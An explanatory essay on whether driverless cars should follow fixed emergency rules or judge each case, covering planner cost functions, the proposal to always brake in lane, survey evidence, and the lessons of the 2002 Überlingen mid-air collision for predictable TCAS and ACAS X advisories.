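# Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement in driverless cars, and the value of predictable behaviour in emergencies

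## How a driverless car decides, and where rules enter

A driverless car uses hardware and software to drive itself with no human at the controls. Engineers call this hardware and software the automated driving system, or ADS. The best-known driverless cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis in several American cities. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it reports a total of more than 200 million driverless miles.

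The developers of a driverless car can write its response to an emergency in advance, or they can let the software work one out from the situation. A response written in advance is easier to announce and check, but it can go badly wrong in a situation the developers did not foresee. One worked out on the spot may suit the case better, but other people find it harder to anticipate and investigators find its errors harder to trace. A single car usually uses both approaches, at different points in the software between its sensors and its brakes.

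### From sensor to brake

Waymo's first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), describes how the car decides as a series of four questions that human drivers also have to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do?

Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked cars on a residential street. Cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, detect a small moving object near the kerb. Perception software groups the measurements into one object, estimates its speed and heading, and classifies it as a ball, an animal, a plastic bag or unknown. Prediction software estimates where the object, the cyclist behind and the oncoming van will be over the next few seconds. The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, then compares holding speed, braking and moving left. Control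 software turns the choice into brake pressure and a steering angle, and the process repeats with new measurements.

The ball is nearly harmless, but a child the sensors cannot yet detect may be running after it. If the car slows for that possibility, it is because someone wrote a rule linking balls to children or a model learned the link from driving data. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video of nearly the same event. Two small dogs chase a ball into the street past parked vehicles, children chase the dogs, and the car brakes suddenly for the first dog. The video does not show whether the software treated the dog only as an obstacle or also allowed for what might come next.

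The stages are less separate now than they were in 2017. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that covers most of them. One part quickly combines sensor data to identify objects. A slower part, a vision-language model that relates images to general knowledge, handles rare scenes. Both feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a planner using only geometry would drive through, but the slower model can prompt a detour or a U-turn.

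### Rules, standards and judgement

A fixed rule specifies in advance how the car should respond to a particular situation. An example would be "If a ball enters the road ahead, slow to walking pace." Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had a rule that its cars should pull over after a side impact. Case-by-case judgement means choosing the manoeuvre in the moment, either by comparing estimated consequences or by running a learned driving model.

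Law adds a third element, the standard, which is a legal test whose content somebody fills in when judging a case, such as "drive carefully and competently". The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 in which a student got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, planned to investigate whether the car had exercised appropriate caution in a school zone. "Appropriate caution" is a standard, so NHTSA can decide after the crash whether 17 mph was too fast beside that queue, but the software had to set the car's speed beforehand.

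*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), compares what each form of law costs and when the cost falls. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court that later judges the act. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S and s, with R larger than S and s larger than r. The rule is then cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds (R − S) / (s − r). A rule for red lights is applied often enough to pass that number easily, but a rule for a burning vehicle across a junction may never reach it.

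Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a standard that gets its content only after they act. Standards are even harder for an ADS to follow, because somebody has to turn them into numbers or training examples before the car can drive by them. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey how researchers do this. German law requires a "sufficient" distance to the vehicle ahead. To turn this into a rule, one group worked with legal experts and drew on court interpretations and on the rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which makes 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another group loosened an existing rule, allowing a 5% tolerance above the speed limit to match how police enforce it.

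Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a rule can be very elaborate and still be a rule. Manas and colleagues describe a scheme with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". That condition is a standard, so an engineer has to define it too. Simple rules cover too much or too little. The ball rule would slow the car sharply even with a lorry close behind it, but would not apply if a child's scooter rolled out with no child on it.

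### Constraints and costs

Inside the planner, the choice between rules and judgement takes a mathematical form. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from optimal control, a method first developed for steering rockets, in which the controller picks the inputs that make a cost function as small as possible. Their basic example is a car that should follow a desired path and steer gently:

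$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's path and the desired path at each of N points, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights the engineers set. Raising C₂ makes the steering smoother but lets the car drift a little off its line, while lowering it keeps the car closer to the line with sharper movements. A cost is therefore a penalty the planner can trade against other penalties, and Gerdes and Thornton match it to consequentialism, the ethical theories that judge an act by its results.

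That formula has no term for the ball or the child. Engineers could add a third penalty for hitting someone, but a large enough reduction in the other penalties could in principle outweigh a collision. Making the new penalty a million times larger than the others makes the calculation numerically unstable, which can produce abrupt or extreme commands. Engineers can instead set a constraint, a limit the planner may not break. The planner then searches only among paths that hit nobody, however hard the car has to steer. Such a constraint corresponds to deontology, the view that some acts are ruled out whatever their results.

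The more constraints engineers add, the more likely it is that some situation will leave no path that satisfies them all, and the software must still choose one. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which holds until no permitted path is left and then becomes a very high penalty. Engineers can rank constraints by giving them different penalties. Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car should give top priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then any other object. This ranking needs only the class of each object and no forecast of injuries, which suits sensors that cannot always make out a person's posture or which way they are facing. It can give a worse total outcome, for example by allowing heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise, but Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept that in return for clarity.

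They would treat breaking most traffic laws as a penalty to be weighed, not as something ruled out by a hard constraint, since that is how people treat it. They show why with a simulation in which a car on a two-lane road comes up behind an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, blocking the road for everyone behind. If the boundaries are softer, it passes on the left where the road allows passing and nothing is coming, or uses the shoulder where the oncoming lane is too dangerous.

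In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Noah Goodall saw "no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software". He proposed that engineers start with widely agreed rules and later let machine learning operate within them.

Something like that division is now in service. In the design that Waymo describes, a learned model proposes paths, and an independent layer on board checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The reason for mixing methods is that a planner built only from constraints gets stuck, one built only from costs can give up things that nobody wants given up, and a single learned model from camera to steering wheel is hard for anyone to inspect. Manas and colleagues similarly find in the research literature that formal rules are often insufficient alone and that hybrids are increasingly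 necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems instead, though the description comes from Waymo's own vice president of onboard software, who was arguing against them. Waymo's checking layer is itself partly AI, so it is probably not a list of rules that a regulator could read.

### Predictable to whom

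Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what the car will do, and it depends a great deal on who is predicting.

Other road users expect cars to behave as human drivers usually do, so a driverless car can seem odd because it obeys the law. Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early cars had difficulties at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop fully, while human drivers often roll through. Manas and colleagues warn that a car which never nudges forward at such a junction "might sit forever". In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in a school zone, unlike many humans. This is good for the children, but it surprises a driver behind who expects the car to go a few miles an hour over the limit.

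Before they arrive, emergency crews need to know whether a stopped car will stay stopped while a firefighter walks in front of it, and whether it will follow a hand signal. Crews can learn a fixed response in training, but it is harder to train for a car that interprets each scene afresh. Waymo gives a police officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of where it would use its vision-language model, which supplies "hints" to the driving software and is too slow to control the car directly.

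Engineers and regulators, unlike people on the street, have the code, the simulator and the logs. They can also use these for an audit, to find out after the event why the car acted as it did and whether a correction works. For example, Manas and colleagues describe a monitor that logs a car crossing its lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle and marks the deviation as acceptable.

The gap between these groups explains how deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, can still surprise people on the street. Suppose a planner like the one in the blocked-lane simulation meets three badly parked vans on a long road. It overtakes the first in a passing zone, stops behind the second, where engineers have made both boundaries hard, and uses the shoulder to get around the third. An engineer who knew the planner's weights could have forecast all three manoeuvres,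 but a driver following behind would see the car do three different things about what looked like the same van.

### How a response fails

A car's response to an emergency can fail because the rule was wrong, because the software misread the facts, or because nobody had foreseen the situation. As an example of a wrong rule, suppose engineers have programmed the car to ignore small objects so that it does not brake for litter. When a ball rolls into the road with a child running after it, the perception system measures the ball correctly, the planner applies the rule exactly, and the car drives on towards the child. Engineers can fix this kind of failure by rewriting the rule.

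Suppose instead that the rule is a good one, to slow down for balls, but the car's perception system labels the ball a plastic bag. The car never applies the rule, so rewriting it would not help. Such errors can also be dangerous with road signs. Manas and colleagues note that slight changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

An example of an unforeseen situation is a lorry shedding a load of footballs on a motorway. The car identifies the balls correctly, and its rule of slowing for a ball in case a child follows is sound for the streets its designers had in mind. On the motorway, however, the rule brings the car almost to a halt in fast traffic with no child nearby. Since a better rule could always have covered the motorway, whether this counts as a wrong rule or an unforeseen situation depends on what the designers had considered, and an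 investigator needs their design records to decide. Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions beforehand, because thirty yes-or-no conditions already give more than a billion combinations.

Case-by-case judgement can fail in the same ways. The weights or the inputs may be wrong, or the training data may contain nothing like the scene.

### Stopping, and asking for help

When an ADS cannot or should not go on, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. In 2017 Waymo equated this with "a safe stop" and fitted a second computer to bring the car to one if the main computer failed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, includes the ability to reach this state without a human taking over in its definition of a Level 4 system, the class to which Waymo assigns its cars. Stopping is itself a fixed rule and, like other rules, it can fail, so the condition does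 not always minimise risk. A stopped car may block an ambulance or, as in the simulation, may double the size of the obstacle it stopped for.

Many situations that the software cannot resolve go to remote assistance staff, who respond to the car's requests for help or suggest a path, usually without steering it. This adds human judgement, but only as fast as a person watching a screen can respond. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911. At 17 mph a car travels its own length in well under a second, so remote staff had no time to help with the braking.

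## The proposal that a car should always brake in its lane

When something appears at close range in front of a driverless car, the software has about a second to act, which is too little time for remote staff to help. The simplest rule its developers could write is to brake as hard as the tyres allow, stay in the lane and never swerve towards someone else.

Philosophers have mostly discussed such moments as versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a car must hit either the people ahead of it or someone beside the road, and its designers have to choose between them in advance. The brake-in-lane rule removes the need for that choice. The car has to detect its lane and the obstacle in it, but it doesn't have to identify who is standing on the pavement.

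### The argument from tyre grip

Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, defends the rule in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, with no other vehicle involved.

Her argument starts from the uncertainty of real collisions. The outcomes in the trolley problem are known, but small changes in the angle or speed of a real collision can greatly change the injuries. Designers therefore have to choose between risks, and their choice applies to every car of that model.

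Most of the risk comes from the car's momentum, so the surest way to reduce it is to slow down quickly. Davnall cites Rosén and Sander, who found that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

The next premise is that tyres have limited grip, which Davnall compares to a budget that braking and steering share. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but too much force makes it slide. A car that swerves has less grip left for braking, so if it still hits something, it does so at a higher speed. If it brakes and steers too hard for the available grip, it skids, and it may then spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants least. In figures that Davnall quotes from D. C. Richards, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in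 an impact on the driver's side. At 40 mph the risks are 17% and 85%.

Davnall argues that because swerving is riskier than braking in lane, it could be justified only if the car could determine that hitting whatever is ahead would be far worse than hitting whatever is to the side. A car's sensors view a crowd from the side and cannot count the people at the back. They cannot reliably tell a frail person from a sturdy one under ordinary clothes. A car could look people up in databases only if it tracked everyone around it all the time, which would be a serious breach of privacy. Even an empty car on a straight road with flat verges would need to establish that the grip was even and that the grass hid no ditch. People may also move into the path of the swerve, as when children who have run into the road jump back towards the pavement.

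Davnall concludes that a car should always brake in a straight line when no other vehicle is involved. She allows steering on a bend to keep the car in its lane, since a car that has slowed properly for the bend has grip to spare.

### What the rule costs

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much grip matters. Take an ideal car that can accelerate at a = 7 m/s² in any direction, reacts with no delay and has to move y = 2 m sideways to miss an obstacle. At speed v, the distances it needs are:

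$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve clear | Impact speed if the car brakes for an obstacle at the swerving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.0 m | 6.3 m | no impact |
| 38 km/h | 8.0 m | 8.0 m | no impact |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 10.5 m | 24 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 35.3 m | 16.8 m | 58 km/h |

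Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to speed. In this model, the rule causes no extra collisions below about 38 km/h, because a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer clear. At 17 mph (27 km/h), the speed of the Waymo that hit the student in Santa Monica, the ideal car needs 4.1 m to stop and 5.7 m to swerve.

A car that follows the rule at 50 km/h and brakes for an obstacle 10.5 m ahead hits it at about 24 km/h, while a perfect swerve would miss it. But the perfect swerve uses all the grip for steering, so if it goes wrong, the car hits something at close to 50 km/h. On Rosén and Sander's figures, a pedestrian's risk of death at 24 km/h is less than a fifth of the risk at 50 km/h. If a failed swerve means hitting a pedestrian at that speed, the swerve has to succeed more than four times in five to be the safer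 choice.

Real cars do worse than this. If steering takes a quarter of a second longer than braking to take effect, swerving at 50 km/h loses its advantage. Even the ideal car is still moving sideways at about 19 km/h when it clears the obstacle, and it travels another 2 m sideways before it straightens up. It ends up 4 m to the side of where it started, which on most roads puts it in the next lane or on the pavement. If someone is already there, the car hits them instead of the obstacle. It could also lose control if it crosses a patch of gravel or a wet drain cover while swerving.

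The same model also counts against part of Davnall's case. She describes swerving around anything within the stopping distance as "always a wildly risky manoeuvre". If a car travelling at 80 km/h brakes in a straight line for an obstacle 30 m ahead, it hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Moving 2 m sideways in that distance takes a sideways acceleration of only 2.2 m/s², less than a third of the available grip. On a wide, empty road this would be a brisk lane change that many drivers could manage. At higher speeds, then, the case for the rule depends less on tyre grip than on how well the car can tell whether the next lane is clear.

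A driverless car can deal with uncertainty without following a fixed rule. Tolksdorf (2026) describes a planner that accounts for late and noisy detection of pedestrians and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk.

### The argument from the duty of care

Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who worked with Thornton on constraints and costs, derives a similar rule from the law. He and engineers at Ford set out the full argument in D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of when, if ever, an automated car may ethically break a traffic rule.

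The first premise is that traffic codes, court decisions and jury instructions together form a social contract, which reflects what society has decided drivers owe each other. Under this contract, every driver owes every other road user a duty of care, which is a duty to take reasonable care to avoid hitting them. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code or appeal decisions that obliges a driver to work out which crash would be best for society.

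American courts recognise a defence of necessity, which allows a driver to break a traffic rule to prevent something worse. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues simplify that last test by treating any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the planner does not have to predict injuries.

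They then add the strict condition that the car may not breach its duty to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another. If a cyclist swings in front of the car, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, but it may not steer into an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong. Gerdes says the car should settle the conflict with the person who created it "without bringing other people into it".

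Gerdes's approach is close to Davnall's rule, but the two differ when the next lane is empty. Gerdes would let the car cross a double yellow line to miss a bicycle if nothing is coming, while Davnall's argument favours staying in lane and hitting the bicycle as slowly as possible. Case law supports Gerdes. A Texas court held that leaving the lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. California's jury instructions cite a 1959 decision that ordinary care includes "swerving or altering his course" when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A car that only ever braked might therefore fall short of the duty of care in California.

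The law gives less support to the strict condition. Necessity, as Florida defines it, involves weighing one harm against another, so a court could in principle excuse a driver who caused a small harm to a bystander to prevent a much larger one. D'Amato and colleagues choose to rule this out, citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that saving more people does not justify violating one person's rights. If several children run into the road and one adult is standing on the pavement, the car brakes towards the children, however many there are, because the adult has no part in the conflict. Anyone who thinks the number of people at risk should matter will object. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects several arguments for setting such cases aside, including the argument that they will never happen.

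Regulators have also treated braking as the starting point. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive while a person stays ready to take over. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, it permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe for the occupants and everyone else as braking, causes no collision in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and in his own name. German law forbids weighing people's personal features in an unavoidable crash, and he reads it as similarly requiring a car to foresee the outcome of a swerve before attempting one. He concludes that braking must be the default until cars can make such forecasts reliably.

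### What people think the car should do

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested whether people would accept the rule. In their first experiment, 872 people read about a driverless car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could brake in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others read that the car could not estimate it.

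Most people wanted the car to stay in its lane. *To Crash or Swerve?*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release about the study, gives the share as more than 85%, falling to about 70% when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander. When both risks were 50%, people still judged staying more acceptable. Meder and colleagues found that preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the risk to the bystander was unknown. They concluded that people see an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

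The second experiment, with 766 people, measured judgements made after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, people's views did not depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred the swerve when it had hit no one, but less than 20% did after a collision. A company whose car brakes in its lane can therefore expect steadier public judgement than one whose car swerves and hits someone.

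Other experiments suggest a weaker preference for staying in lane. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes two studies in which either a pedestrian or the car's passenger had to die. In one version the pedestrian died if the car kept its course, and in the other only if it changed course. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in both versions, so most seem to have chosen whom to protect and paid little attention to which option involved steering. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants found swerving more acceptable when it put one life at risk to save four than when it put one at risk to save one. The results differ partly because participants were asked different questions. Meder and colleagues asked about uncertain collisions with one person on each side, which is closer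 to what a car's sensors could report than a choice between certain deaths.

Experts disagree as well. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who develop or regulate automated vehicles or work in related fields. The interviewers presented two scenarios. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, for example by adding people or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see what would shift each person's opinion.

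Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives saved, and ten considered obeying the rules of the road most important. Eight would not send the car onto the pavement however the interviewers changed the scenario, because the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. Three insisted on protecting the occupant. One expert objected on practical grounds to letting cars leave the lane in listed circumstances, saying "you'll soon run out of lists". The interviews do not directly test the brake-in-lane rule, since neither scenario offered braking as an option. A few experts raised braking anyway, and one replied that the car might stop before it reached the boulder.

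### Whether other drivers expect it

Davnall argues that a car braking in its lane behaves in the way "easiest for the children to predict and react to", and that the rule matches what road users already expect of human drivers. She offers no measurements, but this is plausible for people in front of the car, who can see it coming and assume it will not veer. The driver behind can be sure that the car will stay in its lane and still not know when it will brake. Braking for a visible child makes sense to people in front and behind, but if the car brakes for a plastic bag, or for something only its sensors have detected, the driver behind gets no warning until the brake lights come on.

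Davnall accepts that hard braking increases the risk of being hit from behind, but expects most such crashes to be mild because both vehicles start at the same speed. A slow reaction can make the crash more serious. Suppose a driver follows one second behind another car at 50 km/h, and both vehicles can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts within a second stops in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the stationary car at about 35 km/h. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether surprise delays the driver by half a second, and neither Davnall nor Meder and colleagues measured how surprised following drivers are. Crash records could help answer this if they let researchers compare how often drivers run into automated and human-driven cars that have just braked hard on the same roads.

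The legal position is also less settled than Davnall suggests. She argues that the following driver will be at fault for not keeping a safe distance. Florida law presumes this, but D'Amato and colleagues cite an appeal case, *Tozier v. Jarvis*, in which the judges listed an unexpected stop by the vehicle in front as one ground for rebutting the presumption.

Davnall herself gives an example where the rule works badly. A tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane and lands in front of the car, with a large truck close behind. The car would do best to brake gently and run over the tarpaulin, but it would first have to identify the tarpaulin correctly and judge that it is worth hitting. Davnall still leans towards hard braking as a general policy, because manufacturers would have to give the same discretion to every car they build, and some of those cars would misjudge what was in front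 of them.

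## Aircraft collision avoidance and the 2002 Überlingen crash

Davnall had no measurements of how much it helps when other road users can anticipate a car's emergency manoeuvre, but aviation has better evidence. Airliners carry a system that gives pilots an instruction when two aircraft are about to collide. Investigators have reconstructed the Überlingen crash, in which one crew followed its instruction and the other did not, almost second by second.

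### One climbs, the other descends

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It needs no equipment on the ground. A computer on board queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that reply with the aircraft's altitude. It recalculates every second how long it will be until each one is at its closest.

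BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's account of the Überlingen crash, describes the collision-avoidance warnings pilots receive at cruising height. When the closest approach is 48 seconds away, a recorded voice announces "traffic, traffic" to prompt the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it announces a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". The pilot should start climbing within five seconds and reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

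If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The logic is designed to keep the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude, so the lower one is normally told to descend.

### The collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, approaching each other at right angles. Controllers in Zurich managed the airspace.

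A controller was working alone there while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport. Technicians were also changing the centre's systems, which had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him.

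Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had now noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down 36 seconds before the collision. In the same second, TCAS announced "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing.

The Boeing's captain followed his advisory. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending. The controller then repeated his order and said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left.

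With 22 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster. Nine seconds later they radioed that they were making a "TCAS descent", but the controller was dealing with the Airbus and did not register the message. With eight seconds left, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot spoke up again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

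TCAS could reverse an advisory only under strict conditions, which its designers had added so that frequent reversals would not undermine pilots' trust. One was that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost together, and the BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were never met. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. A modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the Boeing's advisory, which would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had complied.

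### The coordination argument

Either descent would have been safe if the other aircraft had stayed level. The first two rows of the table below use the altitude of the collision. The third row assumes that both crews react after five seconds, accelerate vertically at a quarter of g and then hold a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, which moves each aircraft about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available.

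| Tupolev | Boeing | Approximate vertical gap when the paths cross |
|---|---|---|
| Descends as it did | Stays level | 1,110 feet |
| Stays level | Descends as it did | 1,110 feet |
| Climbs at the standard rate | Descends at the standard rate | 1,470 feet |
| Descends as it did | Descends as it did | Collision |

Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each side's best move depends on what the other side will do. Descending was reasonable for the Tupolev's crew if they assumed that the controller was managing both aircraft. The BFU accepts that this could look correct to the instructor, and suggests that he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction. The Boeing's captain was following an instruction that relied on the Tupolev climbing.

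Disobeying an advisory can therefore be worse than never receiving one. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, which uses the international name for such systems, a crew that ignores an advisory restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's computer and leaves that aircraft less protected than if their own had carried no ACAS.

More careful judgement in the cockpit would probably not have helped. Some of the Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height they could not judge its altitude or path by eye. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he could not see the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. One reason to obey TCAS is that it has more recent information than the people who might overrule it.

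### The rule on which instruction prevails

Before the crash, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, let pilots use "their best judgement" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory in one passage and treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions in others. In Kaplow's terms, the crew had a standard, although TCAS required a rule. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident, and in October 2002 it recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says.

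ICAO now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets the same order of priority in British law. Pilots may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take precedence. Seeing another aircraft is a weaker reason, because it may not be the one that triggered the advisory. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asked for changes to flight manuals so that pilots do not rely on a sighting that contradicts TCAS.

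Crews do not always follow TCAS advisories. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a near miss in which a controller ordered a Boeing 767 crew to climb just before TCAS told them to descend. The crew of an Airbus A319 followed their own TCAS advisory to climb, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

People also have to be able to understand a fixed instruction under stress. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* records many cases in which they climbed or descended faster instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains. The designers kept the rule that all pilots must follow their advisories but, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, also added reversal logic for encounters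 in which one aircraft moves against its advisory.

### A computed choice among fixed instructions

The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, chooses its instructions using a probabilistic model of where the other aircraft is likely to go, rather than hard-coded rules, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA has been developing ACAS X since 2008, and a European Commission regulation (2025) lets airliners carry one version, ACAS Xa, in place of TCAS.

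Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain how engineers compute the advice. They describe an encounter with five variables and divide the possible values into a grid. They then treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next. A near collision carries a large negative value, and issuing an advisory carries a small one, which discourages needless alarms. In its usual form, the score Q of taking action a in situation s is:

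$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

R is the immediate value, P is the probability of moving to situation s′, and the last term is the score of the best action available there. A computer solves the equation in advance for the whole grid and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the software interpolates between grid points and, with some additional heuristics, picks the action with the highest score.

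ACAS X uses case-by-case judgement in that it compares estimated consequences, but its designers limited the result to 16 advisories and "clear of conflict". A pilot could not use the table to predict which advisory will come, but knows what each one requires. ACAS Xa is also compatible with TCAS, so crews with different equipment can still receive complementary instructions.

### Checking the table

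Near collisions are too rare for flight trials alone to show whether such a table works. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulations that compared a revised ACAS Xa with TCAS in encounters representing about thirty billion flight hours. Simulation can estimate how often a system fails, but it cannot rule out failures in situations nobody simulated.

Mathematical proof can show, within its assumptions, that following an advisory will keep two aircraft apart. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that the collision avoidance system's main table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions and would produce at least half a trillion cases, too many to verify directly. Researchers have instead proved which combinations of position and speed are safe for a given advisory, meaning that a pilot who follows it will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other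 aircraft. Engineers can then check the table's advice against these safe combinations without analysing how the optimiser produced it, much as a checking layer can test a path from a learned driving model.

Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, but neither aircraft at Überlingen did. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can manoeuvre independently and perhaps unhelpfully. They prove that a pilot who starts in a safe region always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, as long as the other aircraft manoeuvres within set limits. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that the earlier models also depend on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. Engineers can use these proofs to test the table, but the proofs do not show that every entry in it is safe.

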